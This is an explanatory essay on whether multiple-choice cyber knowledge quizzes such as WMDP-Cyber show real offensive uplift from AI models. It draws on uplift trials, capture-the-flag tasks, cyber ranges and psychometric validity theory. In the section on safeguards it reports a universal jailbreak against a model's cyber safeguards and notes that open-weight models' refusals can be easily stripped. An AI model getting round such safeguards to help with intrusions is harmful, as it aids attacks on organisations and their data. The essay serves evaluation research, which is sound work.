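# Do Multiple-Choice Cyber Knowledge Scores Measure Real Offensive Uplift?

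## What cyber tests of AI models are asked to show

Cyber capability evaluations test whether an AI model can attack computer systems or help a person attack them. They are a type of dangerous-capability evaluation, a category that also covers biological and chemical weapons. AI companies run them before releasing a model, as do government bodies, notably the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested advanced models since November 2023. The results matter for release decisions because every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has published a framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Such frameworks usually require extra safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability.

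The simplest of these tests is a knowledge quiz, a set of multiple-choice questions about security that a computer can mark. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* opens its results with a summary table of capabilities related to catastrophic risk, whose only cybersecurity entry is a quiz called WMDP-Cyber. Meta's new model scored 91.1 percent. The four other models in the table, including one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored between 89.8 and 91.0 percent.

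Neither a score of 90% nor a failing score on a multiple-choice test directly shows whether a model would be useful to a hacker. A break-in also depends on the attacker's existing skill and tools, the target's defenses, and a long series of actions that no multiple-choice question requires.

### Uplift

What people worried about misuse mostly want to know is how much difference the model makes. The usual word for this is uplift: the gain in what an attacker achieves with an AI system compared with what the same attacker achieves without it. As a formula:

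Uplift = P(attack succeeds | actor with AI) − P(attack succeeds | same actor with existing tools)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice with a search engine and free hacking software breaks into a badly maintained office server in 5 attempts out of 100, and in 25 out of 100 with a chatbot as well. The uplift is 20 percentage points. The same chatbot might raise a professional's successes against that server from 90 to 92, an uplift of 2 points. Against a well-defended bank, the novice might fail every time with or without the chatbot, an uplift of zero, even though the model's quiz score is the same in all three cases.

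Uplift depends on the actor and the target as well as the model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial at the research institute RAND, estimated a gain of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants on its easiest attack, though most of the study's estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that, for biological threats, states may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands.

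Uplift also depends on what counts as "existing tools". One developer's cyber threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), concerns uplift to a "moderately skilled actor" that goes "beyond other publicly available research or tools". That wording specifies both an actor and a baseline, which many such statements don't. But the baseline shifts because older AI models are now among the publicly available tools, so a new model could offer a large uplift over a search engine and hardly any over last year's chatbot. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who run studies of this kind and lists shifting baselines among the problems those researchers reported.

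The form of access matters too. Participants in the RAND trial used chatbots. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. The models were also newer, so the change of access explains only some unknown part of the difference in results.

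Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to define uplift as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, rather than as a difference. A ratio has no units, which makes it easier to compare studies that score different things, but it hides the absolute success rates. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent and a rise from 10 to 50 percent both give a ratio of five, though the second would mean far more break-ins. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible. That may be right, but zero successes in a small group of volunteers is weak evidence that the true rate is zero. A difference stays finite in that case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also uses a difference in risk, and makes the probability of success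 depend on the time an attacker invests, so both sides of the comparison need the same number of hours.

The formula leaves out the number of attacks. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at a 2 percent success rate can expect two successes. If AI lets the same attacker make 1,000 attempts at the same rate, the expected number rises to 20, although the uplift per attempt is zero. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) separates "capability uplift" from "throughput uplift" for this reason. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) goes further and distinguishes efficacy (a better chance per attack), volume (more attacks) and target (larger or better-defended victims).

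Uplift can also be negative. A chatbot can lead a beginner to waste an afternoon on an approach that doesn't work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

### Knowledge, autonomous ability and human gain

A test's construct is the quality it is meant to measure. Discussions of AI and hacking tend to merge three constructs: what a model knows, what it can do on its own with tools, and what a person gains from using it.

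Password cracking illustrates the difference between a model's knowledge, its autonomous ability and what a person gains from using it. A quiz might list four methods of scrambling passwords and ask which one best resists guessing. A model that picks the right option has shown knowledge. To show autonomous ability, a model with control of a computer has to find a file of scrambled passwords, recognize the format, choose and run a cracking program, notice that the first word list has failed, try another and log in with a recovered password. A model could have the knowledge without this ability. Even if a model does all this well, someone who cracks passwords every week may gain nothing from it. A novice may also gain nothing, if it never occurs to them to look for the file.

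*Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, by Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, starts from the first of these distinctions. It separates knowledge from capability, which it defines as the ability to apply knowledge and know-how to reach a goal.

To separate what an AI can do alone from how much it helps people, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. A quiz score cannot replace any of them. Comparing people with and without the AI measures the uplift, and the AI-only condition shows where it came from. If the AI alone does as well as the pair, the person may simply have been passing along its output. If the pair beats both the person and the AI working alone, the person contributed something, perhaps by spotting a mistake the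 model kept repeating.

### The course of an intrusion

An example of an ordinary attack helps in judging how much of an attack a test covers. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behavior, groups intruders' actions under 15 goals. Real intrusions skip some and repeat others, but a theft of customer records from a mid-sized company might go like this.

The attackers begin with reconnaissance. They read the company's website and its employees' public profiles, and work out which of its machines face the internet and what software they run. Next they need initial access, and MITRE ATT&CK lists targeted phishing emails and weaknesses in public web servers as typical ways to get it. Either may give them a foothold, which is control of one machine, often through an account with very few permissions.

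A limited account lets intruders look around but seldom lets them reach the valuable data, so they next try to gain higher-level permissions on the system, a step called privilege escalation. They commonly do this by exploiting system weaknesses and misconfigurations, according to MITRE ATT&CK. With better permissions, they can collect passwords stored on the machine and use them to log in to other machines. This is called lateral movement, and it may take some time and include wrong turns before they reach the database and copy, encrypt or destroy the records. Throughout, they must avoid setting off alarms, and defenders who notice them can throw them out at any point.

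Some of these stages are much harder for an attacker than others. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call the hard ones bottlenecks and argue that the main danger of AI is that it could make them easy. On this view, testing a model on a stage that was always easy reveals little about risk, however well the model does.

One possible bottleneck depends on the difference between finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system that a threat source could exploit or trigger. An exploit is a working method, usually code, for using that weakness to get something an attacker wants, such as the power to run programs on the victim's machine. A researcher may find an input that crashes a browser and still be far from controlling the browser, because modern software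 has layers of protection that contain the damage. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof-of-concept (a demonstration that a bug exists) shows only that someone can reproduce or reach the bug, not that an attacker could do harm with it. Anthropic described its Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

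Irregular also treats recognizing that a particular machine runs software with a known flaw as a separate skill. This is less glamorous than discovering a new flaw, but it may be all a criminal needs. Even a perfect exploit is only part of a campaign. Anthropic notes that attackers targeting recently patched software also need time and resources to find targets, deliver the exploit and evade detection.

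### Four kinds of test

Evaluators mostly use four formats, and they differ in how much of that story they include.

A knowledge quiz measures the share of multiple-choice security questions that a model answers correctly. The model doesn't interact with any computer system, and nobody tries to use its answers.

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model gets a deliberately vulnerable system that contains a hidden string, the flag. The model must find and exploit the vulnerability to retrieve the flag, and a program checks whether the string matches. Hackers have long competed at these tasks, so public ones often come with a record of how people did.

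A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where an attack requires many linked steps. For example, AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents a corporate network and has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones for scoring. This scoring gives credit for partial progress, unlike that of a simple CTF task.

A human uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without AI and compares what they achieve. It is the only one of the four that measures uplift directly, though on practice targets and with volunteers instead of criminals. It is also slow. The RAND trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, long enough for newer models to appear.

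UK AISI's tests began with chat-based probing, then moved to CTF challenges and later to multi-step attack simulations, or ranges, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In chat-based probing, a specialist questions the model in conversation, sometimes posing as an unsophisticated attacker who wants step-by-step help. The technology news site Verdict reported on broadly similar early work by AISI and the security consultancy Trail of Bits on whether language models could make an attack easier for a novice.

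Probing a model produces impressions rather than scores, and AISI often has only a short time before a model's release. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the team therefore chose automated tests early, skipping the graded question sets that were common in 2023 in favor of CTF tasks, some of which it commissioned. It later moved to ranges because it was dissatisfied with those tasks, especially their simple networks and lack of defensive monitoring. But Ghanem said in the same talk that AISI's ranges assumed the attacker already had initial access, so they did not test whether an attacker could get in by tricking someone with a phishing email.

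UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also describes using quick, cheap automated tests to flag possible concerns, then following up worrying results with slower, more expensive work by experts and sometimes trials with people. The institute warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone, and considers it an open question how far they can substitute for the more expensive methods.

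### Agents, elicitation and safeguards

Two evaluators can give the same model the same task and get different scores, because a good deal depends on the set-up.

CTF tasks and ranges normally test an agent, which is a model that uses tools over many steps without a person dictating each one. Software called a scaffold gives the model its goal. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to choose the next one. On "The Last Ones", the agent had Kali Linux, an operating system with a large collection of security tools, and could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

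Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Evaluators refine the prompts, add tools, raise the token budget, or train the model further on similar tasks. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a better scaffold raised one model's performance on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A low score may therefore only reflect weak elicitation. Scores can also be too high if evaluators tune the set-up on the test tasks, so UK AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing. How much elicitation is appropriate also depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent. Results obtained after weeks of expert tuning are more relevant to a well-funded attacker than to an amateur with a subscription.

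Tests also differ in whether they turn off safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with attacks. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run monitoring systems that block dangerous answers, and ban abusive accounts. A test with safeguards off measures what the model could do for someone who got around them, while a test with them on is closer to what an ordinary customer would get. The RAND trial measured the models and their refusals together. Aguirre and colleagues found that half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those who did needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down.

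UK AISI tested the capabilities and safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's caution that its capability results do not necessarily reflect what the public can access. In the safeguards test, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around refusals that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, a score measured with safeguards on is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because the institute reports that basic techniques can easily remove a model's trained refusals and that users can switch off any separate monitoring.

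## How a test score earns its interpretation

Psychologists had to work out what test scores mean long before anyone tested a language model. Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so test designers need reasons to believe that the answers reflect those qualities. Validity theory is the study of what counts as a good reason, and AI researchers have started to use it.

### What exactly is valid

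Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe some fairly easy cases. An employer may give applicants a block puzzle only to find out who will do the job well. The test works if its scores predict job performance, which is the criterion, the outcome outside the test that the score is supposed to predict. In other cases, the behavior in the test is itself what matters. When a translation agency asks for a sample translation, for example, the tester mainly has to choose a fair sample.

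Many qualities have neither a fully trusted criterion nor an agreed set of tasks that defines them. For these, Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct. Offensive cyber ability is one of these qualities. Evaluators seldom get to watch a model attack a real company, and even then they would learn only how it did against that company.

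Cronbach and Meehl's example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. A correlation describes how closely two sets of measurements follow a straight line. It ranges from 1, when they rise together in a perfect line, through 0, when they have no straight-line relationship, to −1, when one falls in a perfect line as the other rises. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes along with variation in the other, which here is 25 percent.

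That number is enough for predicting sweaty palms. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more support, because other explanations also fit the result. Perhaps X measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more imaginary findings. X also correlates 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. An ambition test should have correlated with career aims, so the lack of correlation is evidence against the ambition explanation.

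If models with high scores on a security quiz also do well at hacking tasks, the quiz may be measuring security skill, or newer and larger models may be better at everything. We can test this by checking whether a history quiz predicts hacking performance just as well.

Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) likewise calls validity a property of what scores mean, not of the test itself. Whether WMDP-Cyber is valid therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from its scores. A score of 80 percent may be good evidence that a model can recall security facts, weaker evidence that it can break into a server, and weaker still that it would help a beginner do so.

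### Testing the same quality in different ways

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the search for rival explanations into a procedure. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent evidence), and measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant evidence).

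A small version for AI models might measure two traits, security skill and data-analysis skill, each with a quiz and a set of hands-on tasks. The correlations below are invented.

| | Security quiz | Data-analysis quiz | Security tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-analysis quiz | 0.85 | | |
| Security tasks | 0.55 | 0.50 | |
| Data-analysis tasks | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

On its own, the 0.55 between the security quiz and the security tasks looks respectable. Campbell and Fiske's first requirement is only that this figure be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. It should also exceed the correlation between the security quiz and the data-analysis tasks, which share neither trait nor method, and it does, barely. But the security quiz should agree more with security tasks than with a quiz on another subject, and here it fails badly, 0.55 against 0.85. Most of what this quiz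 picks up is common to quizzes. (A fourth requirement, that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, needs at least three traits.)

Real data can look worse than this. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's traits by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest, when the 0.74 correlation probably had more to do with how children rate each other.

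A test can also fail when its scores correlate too strongly with scores on a test meant to measure something else. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test had subtests on remembering names and faces, sense of humor, and recognizing mental states. These subtests correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, and generally correlated at least as strongly, often more strongly, with parts of a mental alertness test. The results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate quality.

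Statisticians have since built more elaborate versions of the matrix, though *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* notes that these can fail to reach a solution and that researchers disagree about how to specify them. The original comparisons take some time but need only a table.

Correlations need a spread of scores. The five models in Meta's table scored so close together on WMDP-Cyber that their order could hardly predict anything. Adding models from several years ago would probably make the quiz correlate strongly with almost any other test, because the older models would do worse on both. That correlation would be real, but it would be little help in deciding which of the five is the most dangerous.

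### Two ways a score can mislead

According to Messick, every test has two main threats to construct validity. Construct under-representation means that a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. A quiz can test whether a model knows what lateral movement is, but it doesn't require the model to move between machines without setting off an alarm. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. It can raise scores when the wording of the options gives away the answer or the questions are familiar, and it can lower them when, for example, weak readers fail a science exam because its language is too difficult.

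What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick calls the matter "tricky and contentious". In AI testing, for example, refusals lower the score for an irrelevant reason if the construct is the model's full ability, but they are part of what the test should measure if the construct is the help an ordinary customer would get.

Realistic tests have the same problem. Messick warns that simulations of real tasks contain contextual clues, and that it matters whether people respond to the relevant ones. An agent in a practice network can usually assume a way in exists, because someone built the network for it to attack, while an intruder facing a real company can't assume this.

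Messick also treats the consequences of using a test as part of validity, but bad consequences count against a score's validity only when they come from a flaw in the test. For example, a developer might withhold a harmless model because leaked questions inflated its quiz score, which is a validity problem. If the model really is dangerous and withholding it deprives defenders of a useful tool, any disagreement is about policy rather than the measurement.

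*Defining and distinguishing validity* rejects this wider concept. It argues that a single concept cannot cover both what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified, and proposes a framework that addresses the two questions separately. This separation has some appeal for cyber tests, because measurement specialists can investigate whether a quiz reflects security knowledge but have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept. Under either scheme, someone still has to justify both the meaning of the score and its use.

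### From 80 percent to dangerous help

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats validation as an argument in which the tester first writes down every claim that leads from the answers to the conclusion, then evaluates those claims. Kane's chain has four steps: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Messick describes an earlier paper by Kane in which even the modest use of a test to place students in either remedial algebra or calculus rested on seven assumptions.

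Kane's four steps do not quite cover the claim "the model scores 80 percent on a security quiz, so it gives novices dangerous help", because the model takes the quiz and a novice would carry out the attack. The table therefore includes an extra step, here called transfer, before the decision.

| Step | Claim | Main assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The answers deserve a score of 80 percent | The answer key and the marking are correct | Wrong keys, misread answers, refusals marked as errors |
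| Generalization | The model would score about 80 percent on other questions of this kind | The questions are a fair sample and new to the model | A much lower score on fresh questions |
| Extrapolation | The model can carry out attacks on real systems | Quiz knowledge goes with practical ability | High scorers that fail at hands-on attacks |
| Transfer | A novice achieves more with the model than without it | The novice can get, recognize and use the help, and lacks an equally good source | Novices who do no better with the model |
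| Decision | The help is dangerous enough to require action | The extra harm outweighs the cost of acting | A gain confined to trivial attacks |

**Scoring.** The way a test is scored can distort its results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, describe a reasoning test that told models to answer in a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers. Of the 53 models they tested, 47 scored zero on all 52. Multiple-choice tests are much less prone to this kind of error, but they reward guessing. With four options per question, a model that knows 73 percent of the answers and guesses the rest at random can expect to score about 80 percent.

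A total score also doesn't show which questions the model got right. Messick points out that Kane's algebra example doesn't examine how strength in some skills could make up for weakness in others. Two models could both score 80 percent on a security quiz, one by knowing encryption standards and the other by knowing how to exploit web servers.

**Generalization.** If 200 questions were a random sample from a large pool, a score of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. With 2,000 questions, the margin would be under 2 points. But adding questions doesn't correct for a biased selection, or for a model having seen the questions in training.

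Long practical tests take so much time that a tester can run only a few, and a model's results may depend on which few. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford student project by Ho, tested four models on two simulated targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini did slightly better than Claude Haiku on a business website, finding 8 of 11 planted weaknesses to Haiku's 7, but did far worse on a water-treatment plant, finding 2 of 10 to Haiku's 8. This reversal shows why one scenario isn't enough, though eight runs cannot establish how common such reversals are.

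**Extrapolation** requires quiz scores to be informative about something the quiz doesn't contain. The obvious check is to compare them with hands-on results, as researchers on human skills have done for decades. A hands-on test is a better criterion than a quiz, but it still isn't a real attack. Cronbach and Meehl warn against assuming that the criterion is sounder than the test. In their example, a psychiatrist rates a patient as "rigid" partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which may be no better evidence than the test score the rating is supposed to check. A capture-the-flag score also needs an argument connecting the exercise to real attacks.

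**Transfer** is the step from the model's answers to an attack attempted by someone else. Ordinary tests mostly lack this step, because the person who passes the exam later does the work. Licensing exams for teachers come closest, since their purpose is partly to protect what pupils learn. In an uplift claim, the attacker has to ask the model for the right thing, get past any refusals, notice wrong answers and carry out the instructions. An agent that runs the attack itself removes much of this work, though someone still has to set it up and give it a target. In either case, the claim requires a comparison with existing tools.

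A failed prediction at this step would be hard to interpret. For example, a model might score 90 percent on the quiz, and a trial might then find that novices do no better with it than without it. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations. The test may not measure the construct, so the quiz might capture little besides recall. The theory behind the prediction may be wrong, in which case the model can hack without making its users better at it. Or the experiment may have been a poor test of the prediction, perhaps because it had too few participants. If researchers revise the test or the theory to fit one of these explanations, they need new data to check the revision.

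**Decision.** Even a well-supported claim of uplift doesn't determine where to set the threshold for treating a model as dangerous. If a developer set it at 80 percent on WMDP-Cyber, all five models in Meta's table would cross it, and the test would no longer help in choosing between them.

A low quiz score could be reasonable evidence that a model isn't dangerous even if a high score is poor evidence that it is, because the argument from a low score rests on a more modest assumption. To conclude from a score of 30 percent that a model is unlikely to help novices with serious attacks, an evaluator has to show only that a model with so little knowledge would be of little use, not that knowledge is sufficient for hacking. The conclusion can still be wrong, for instance if the model refused to give answers it knew or if weak elicitation lowered its score.

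### What researchers found when they checked AI benchmarks

Few AI tests come with an argument of this kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The search began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keywords reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out clearly unsuitable papers, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts selected the final 445 and answered a set of questions about each one.

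Of the papers, 78.2 percent defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, although nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Designers took all of the questions from easily available datasets for 12.3 percent of the benchmarks, and some of the questions for another 27.0 percent. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so many published rankings may include differences due to chance.

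Just over half of the papers (53.4 percent) offered some evidence of construct validity. That count is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer papers made comparisons that could have exposed a problem: 35.2 percent compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, and 31.2 percent compared it with a more realistic setting.

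Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations from these findings, including defining the construct, measuring only that construct, planning for leaked questions and analyzing errors. Their figures are a better guide to general practice than to cyber testing, because the search excluded benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, and many cyber tests come from companies and government institutes. Two reviewers who read a sample of 46 papers also agreed only moderately in their answers.

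Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks themselves. They dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings and applied a version of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to the other 48, using rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of their exact scores. Benchmarks of "knowledge" and "reasoning" ranked models so similarly that the two labels did not appear to describe separate abilities.

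The way a test collected and marked its answers also mattered. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject. For example, the rankings from a multiple-choice safety test were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from tests of whether models actually refused harmful requests. The main divide, though, was between free-text tests marked by another AI model and all the other tests. Multiple-choice tests were harder to distinguish from short-answer tests with exact marking, so the study is weaker evidence of an effect specific to multiple choice than the twofold difference suggests.

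The benchmarks included WMDP, in a group of three labeled "unsafe behavior". The model rankings from these three benchmarks matched rankings on general capability tests better than they matched one another. We would expect this pattern if a quiz on hazardous knowledge mostly measured general capability. The pattern doesn't prove this, because the other two benchmarks covered quite different behavior and Desai and colleagues did not analyze WMDP's cyber questions separately. They also left out tasks that take more than one exchange, so the study has no capture-the-flag exercises or cyber ranges to compare with the quiz.

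### Keeping up with new models

All this checking takes time, and developers release new models every few months. By the time a careful validation study appears, few people may still use the models it covers.

Specialists in human testing had a similar complaint, though fast-moving technology wasn't the cause. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, from the exam organization Cambridge Assessment, says that validating a test as the leading theorists proposed would have required "monumental effort", and describes Kane's approach as an attempt to simplify the process. Kane rejected the idea that every test needs every kind of evidence. For a cyber quiz, most of the effort would go into extrapolation and transfer, and little into the marking, which is usually sound. Bean and colleagues also allow for "practical trade-offs". They don't expect every benchmark to meet every item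 on their checklist, but they ask designers to explain what they skipped.

Evaluators also don't have to start again with each model, because a correlation between quiz scores and hands-on results across many models is some evidence about the next one. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models from before and after October 2024 and found broadly the same patterns. Their main study took about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips, but because they published the data, the designer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the results with fairly little computing. The relationship could still break without anyone noticing, for example if developers begin training models heavily on tool use and practical skill rises faster than quiz scores.

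Using a quick test is also less of a problem if the claim is modest. Until a test has enough evidence behind it, Cronbach and Meehl would let practitioners use it only for suggestions to confirm by other means, never as the basis for a final decision. UK AISI comes close to following that rule when it uses quick automated tests to flag concerns for experts to follow up.

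## What research on human skills tests found

Medical schools have to decide how well a written exam measures whether someone can treat patients. *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (Miller, 1990) arranged the possible tests in a pyramid with four levels. *Work based assessment* (Norcini, 2003) describes these as knowledge ("knows"), competence ("knows how"), performance ("shows how") and action ("does"). A student demonstrates knowledge by stating the normal range for blood pressure, competence by explaining how to treat a patient with high blood pressure, and performance by examining an actor playing that patient. Only the top level, action, concerns what a doctor does with real patients on an ordinary working day.

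*Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016) reports that Miller thought no single method could capture medical practice and that each level of his pyramid needed its own method. Miller emphasized simulations, for the "shows how" level. *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021) notes that the top level remained largely unexplored at the time.

The four cyber formats fit this scheme only roughly. A knowledge quiz mostly tests "knows", though harder questions can test "knows how". Memorial University's *Summative Assessment Procedure for Phase 4 Courses* lists ordinary multiple-choice questions under "knows" and higher-order ones under "knows how". A higher-order security question might describe a server's settings and ask which attack would work. CTF tasks and cyber ranges belong under "shows how", because the model has to carry out an attack on an artificial target.

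Human uplift trials also test at the "shows how" level, but they test people using a model, and the result is a difference between two groups. Miller's pyramid instead describes one individual who learns, takes the test and then does the work. Agents don't quite fit the order of the levels either, since an agent can look up a command it doesn't know and so may reach "shows how" without first reaching "knows". None of the four formats reaches "does", which would require a real target.

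### Written tests and job performance

Research on hiring doesn't support the assumption that a test from a higher level of the pyramid is always better evidence. Some employers give applicants a written test of job knowledge, and others give them a work sample, which is a piece of the job. Researchers correlate the scores with job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor.

Schmidt and Hunter (1998) summarized 85 years of this research. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) revised the estimates.

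| Type of test | Estimate by Schmidt and Hunter | Average observed correlation in the newer analysis | Estimate by Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Work samples and written tests seem to predict job performance about equally well. Work samples were slightly ahead in 1998 and slightly behind in 2022. But the two newer figures come from separate sets of studies, and results vary a good deal between settings, so it would be rash to conclude that written tests are better.

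The gap between the observed correlations and the revised estimates comes from a correction for inconsistent ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this noise lowers any correlation with their ratings. Sackett and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.60 for ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Dividing the observed 0.31 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.40. (Some of the work-sample studies used objective measures of performance, for which the assumed reliability was 0.80.)

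Schmidt and Hunter's figures also include a correction for range restriction. Suppose a company hires only the top-scoring half of its applicants and later checks whether the test predicted who did well. Everyone it can check has a high score, so the correlation comes out lower than it would have among all applicants. If the company hired on the test alone, the relationship is:

r(hired) = s × r(all) / √(1 + (s² − 1) × r(all)²)

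Here r is the correlation, and s is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of scores among those hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. Hiring the top half makes s 0.60, so a correlation of 0.50 among all applicants shrinks to 0.33 among those hired. Correcting for range restriction means running the calculation backward, from 0.33 to 0.50.

A correction that large makes sense only if the company hired on the test. But about 80 percent of the studies in this field tested people who already had the job, as the same researchers point out in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). Employers had usually chosen these people in some other way, such as by interview. If interview ratings and test scores correlate at 0.50 or less, the people hired by interview still show at least 90 percent of the applicants' spread in test scores,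 unless the employer hires fewer than about one applicant in ten. Earlier analysts had often applied large corrections anyway. Sackett and colleagues made no correction for range restriction for job-knowledge tests and work samples. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) dispute the Sackett team's general advice against correcting studies of current employees.

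Some of the change since 1998 comes from different data. Schmidt and Hunter's estimate for job knowledge came from a 1972 report on jobs in the petroleum industry, while the revised one uses 59 studies of tests written for the specific job. The relevance of the questions made a difference, as the average observed correlation was only 0.22 across a larger set of 164 studies that included tests with little connection to the job. A security quiz with many questions on encryption standards may be a poor predictor of break-ins for the same reason.

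If quiz scores correlate only weakly with hacking results among the newest AI models, evaluators should usually not correct the correlation for the narrow range of scores. The correction makes sense for employers because they have to choose from the whole pool of applicants, but evaluators mostly compare models that all score near the top.

A test whose scores have a correlation of 0.40 with job performance helps an employer avoid bad hires but is much less help in finding exceptional people. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) illustrates such a correlation with 400 imaginary workers. Of the 100 with low test scores, 47 perform unacceptably, compared with only 2 of the 100 with high scores. But just 15 of the 100 high scorers are superior performers. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities worry mostly about exceptional performance.

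### Written tests and hands-on tests

Supervisors' ratings are an indirect measure of skill. In nine US Army jobs, these ratings correlated 0.18 to 0.28 with soldiers' scores on hands-on tests, while written tests of job knowledge correlated 0.35 to 0.57 with the same scores. Ratings may partly reflect effort, leadership and discipline, so a work sample could measure technical skill well and still predict ratings no better than a written test does.

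A large US military project that began in the early 1980s is more informative for cyber evaluators because it compared written and hands-on tests directly. Across 15 Army, Marine Corps and Navy jobs, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.35 for vehicle mechanics to 0.61 for machine gunners. Correcting for unreliability in both tests raises the correlations somewhat, for example from 0.43 to 0.55 for one group of Navy machinists. The National Research Council considered the link relatively strong but concluded that the tests were "not interchangeable".

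*Assessing the Substitutability of Surrogate Measures of Job Performance* (Laue, Teachout and Harville, 1992) analyzed the Air Force's part of the project, which covered 1,491 airmen in eight jobs. Trained examiners watched each airman work through a set of tasks and marked every step as right or wrong. Four of the jobs also had a multiple-choice test, whose scores correlated 0.59 on average with the hands-on scores after a correction for range restriction. Laue and colleagues wanted a cheaper substitute for the hands-on test and had set a threshold of 0.90, which none of the measures reached.

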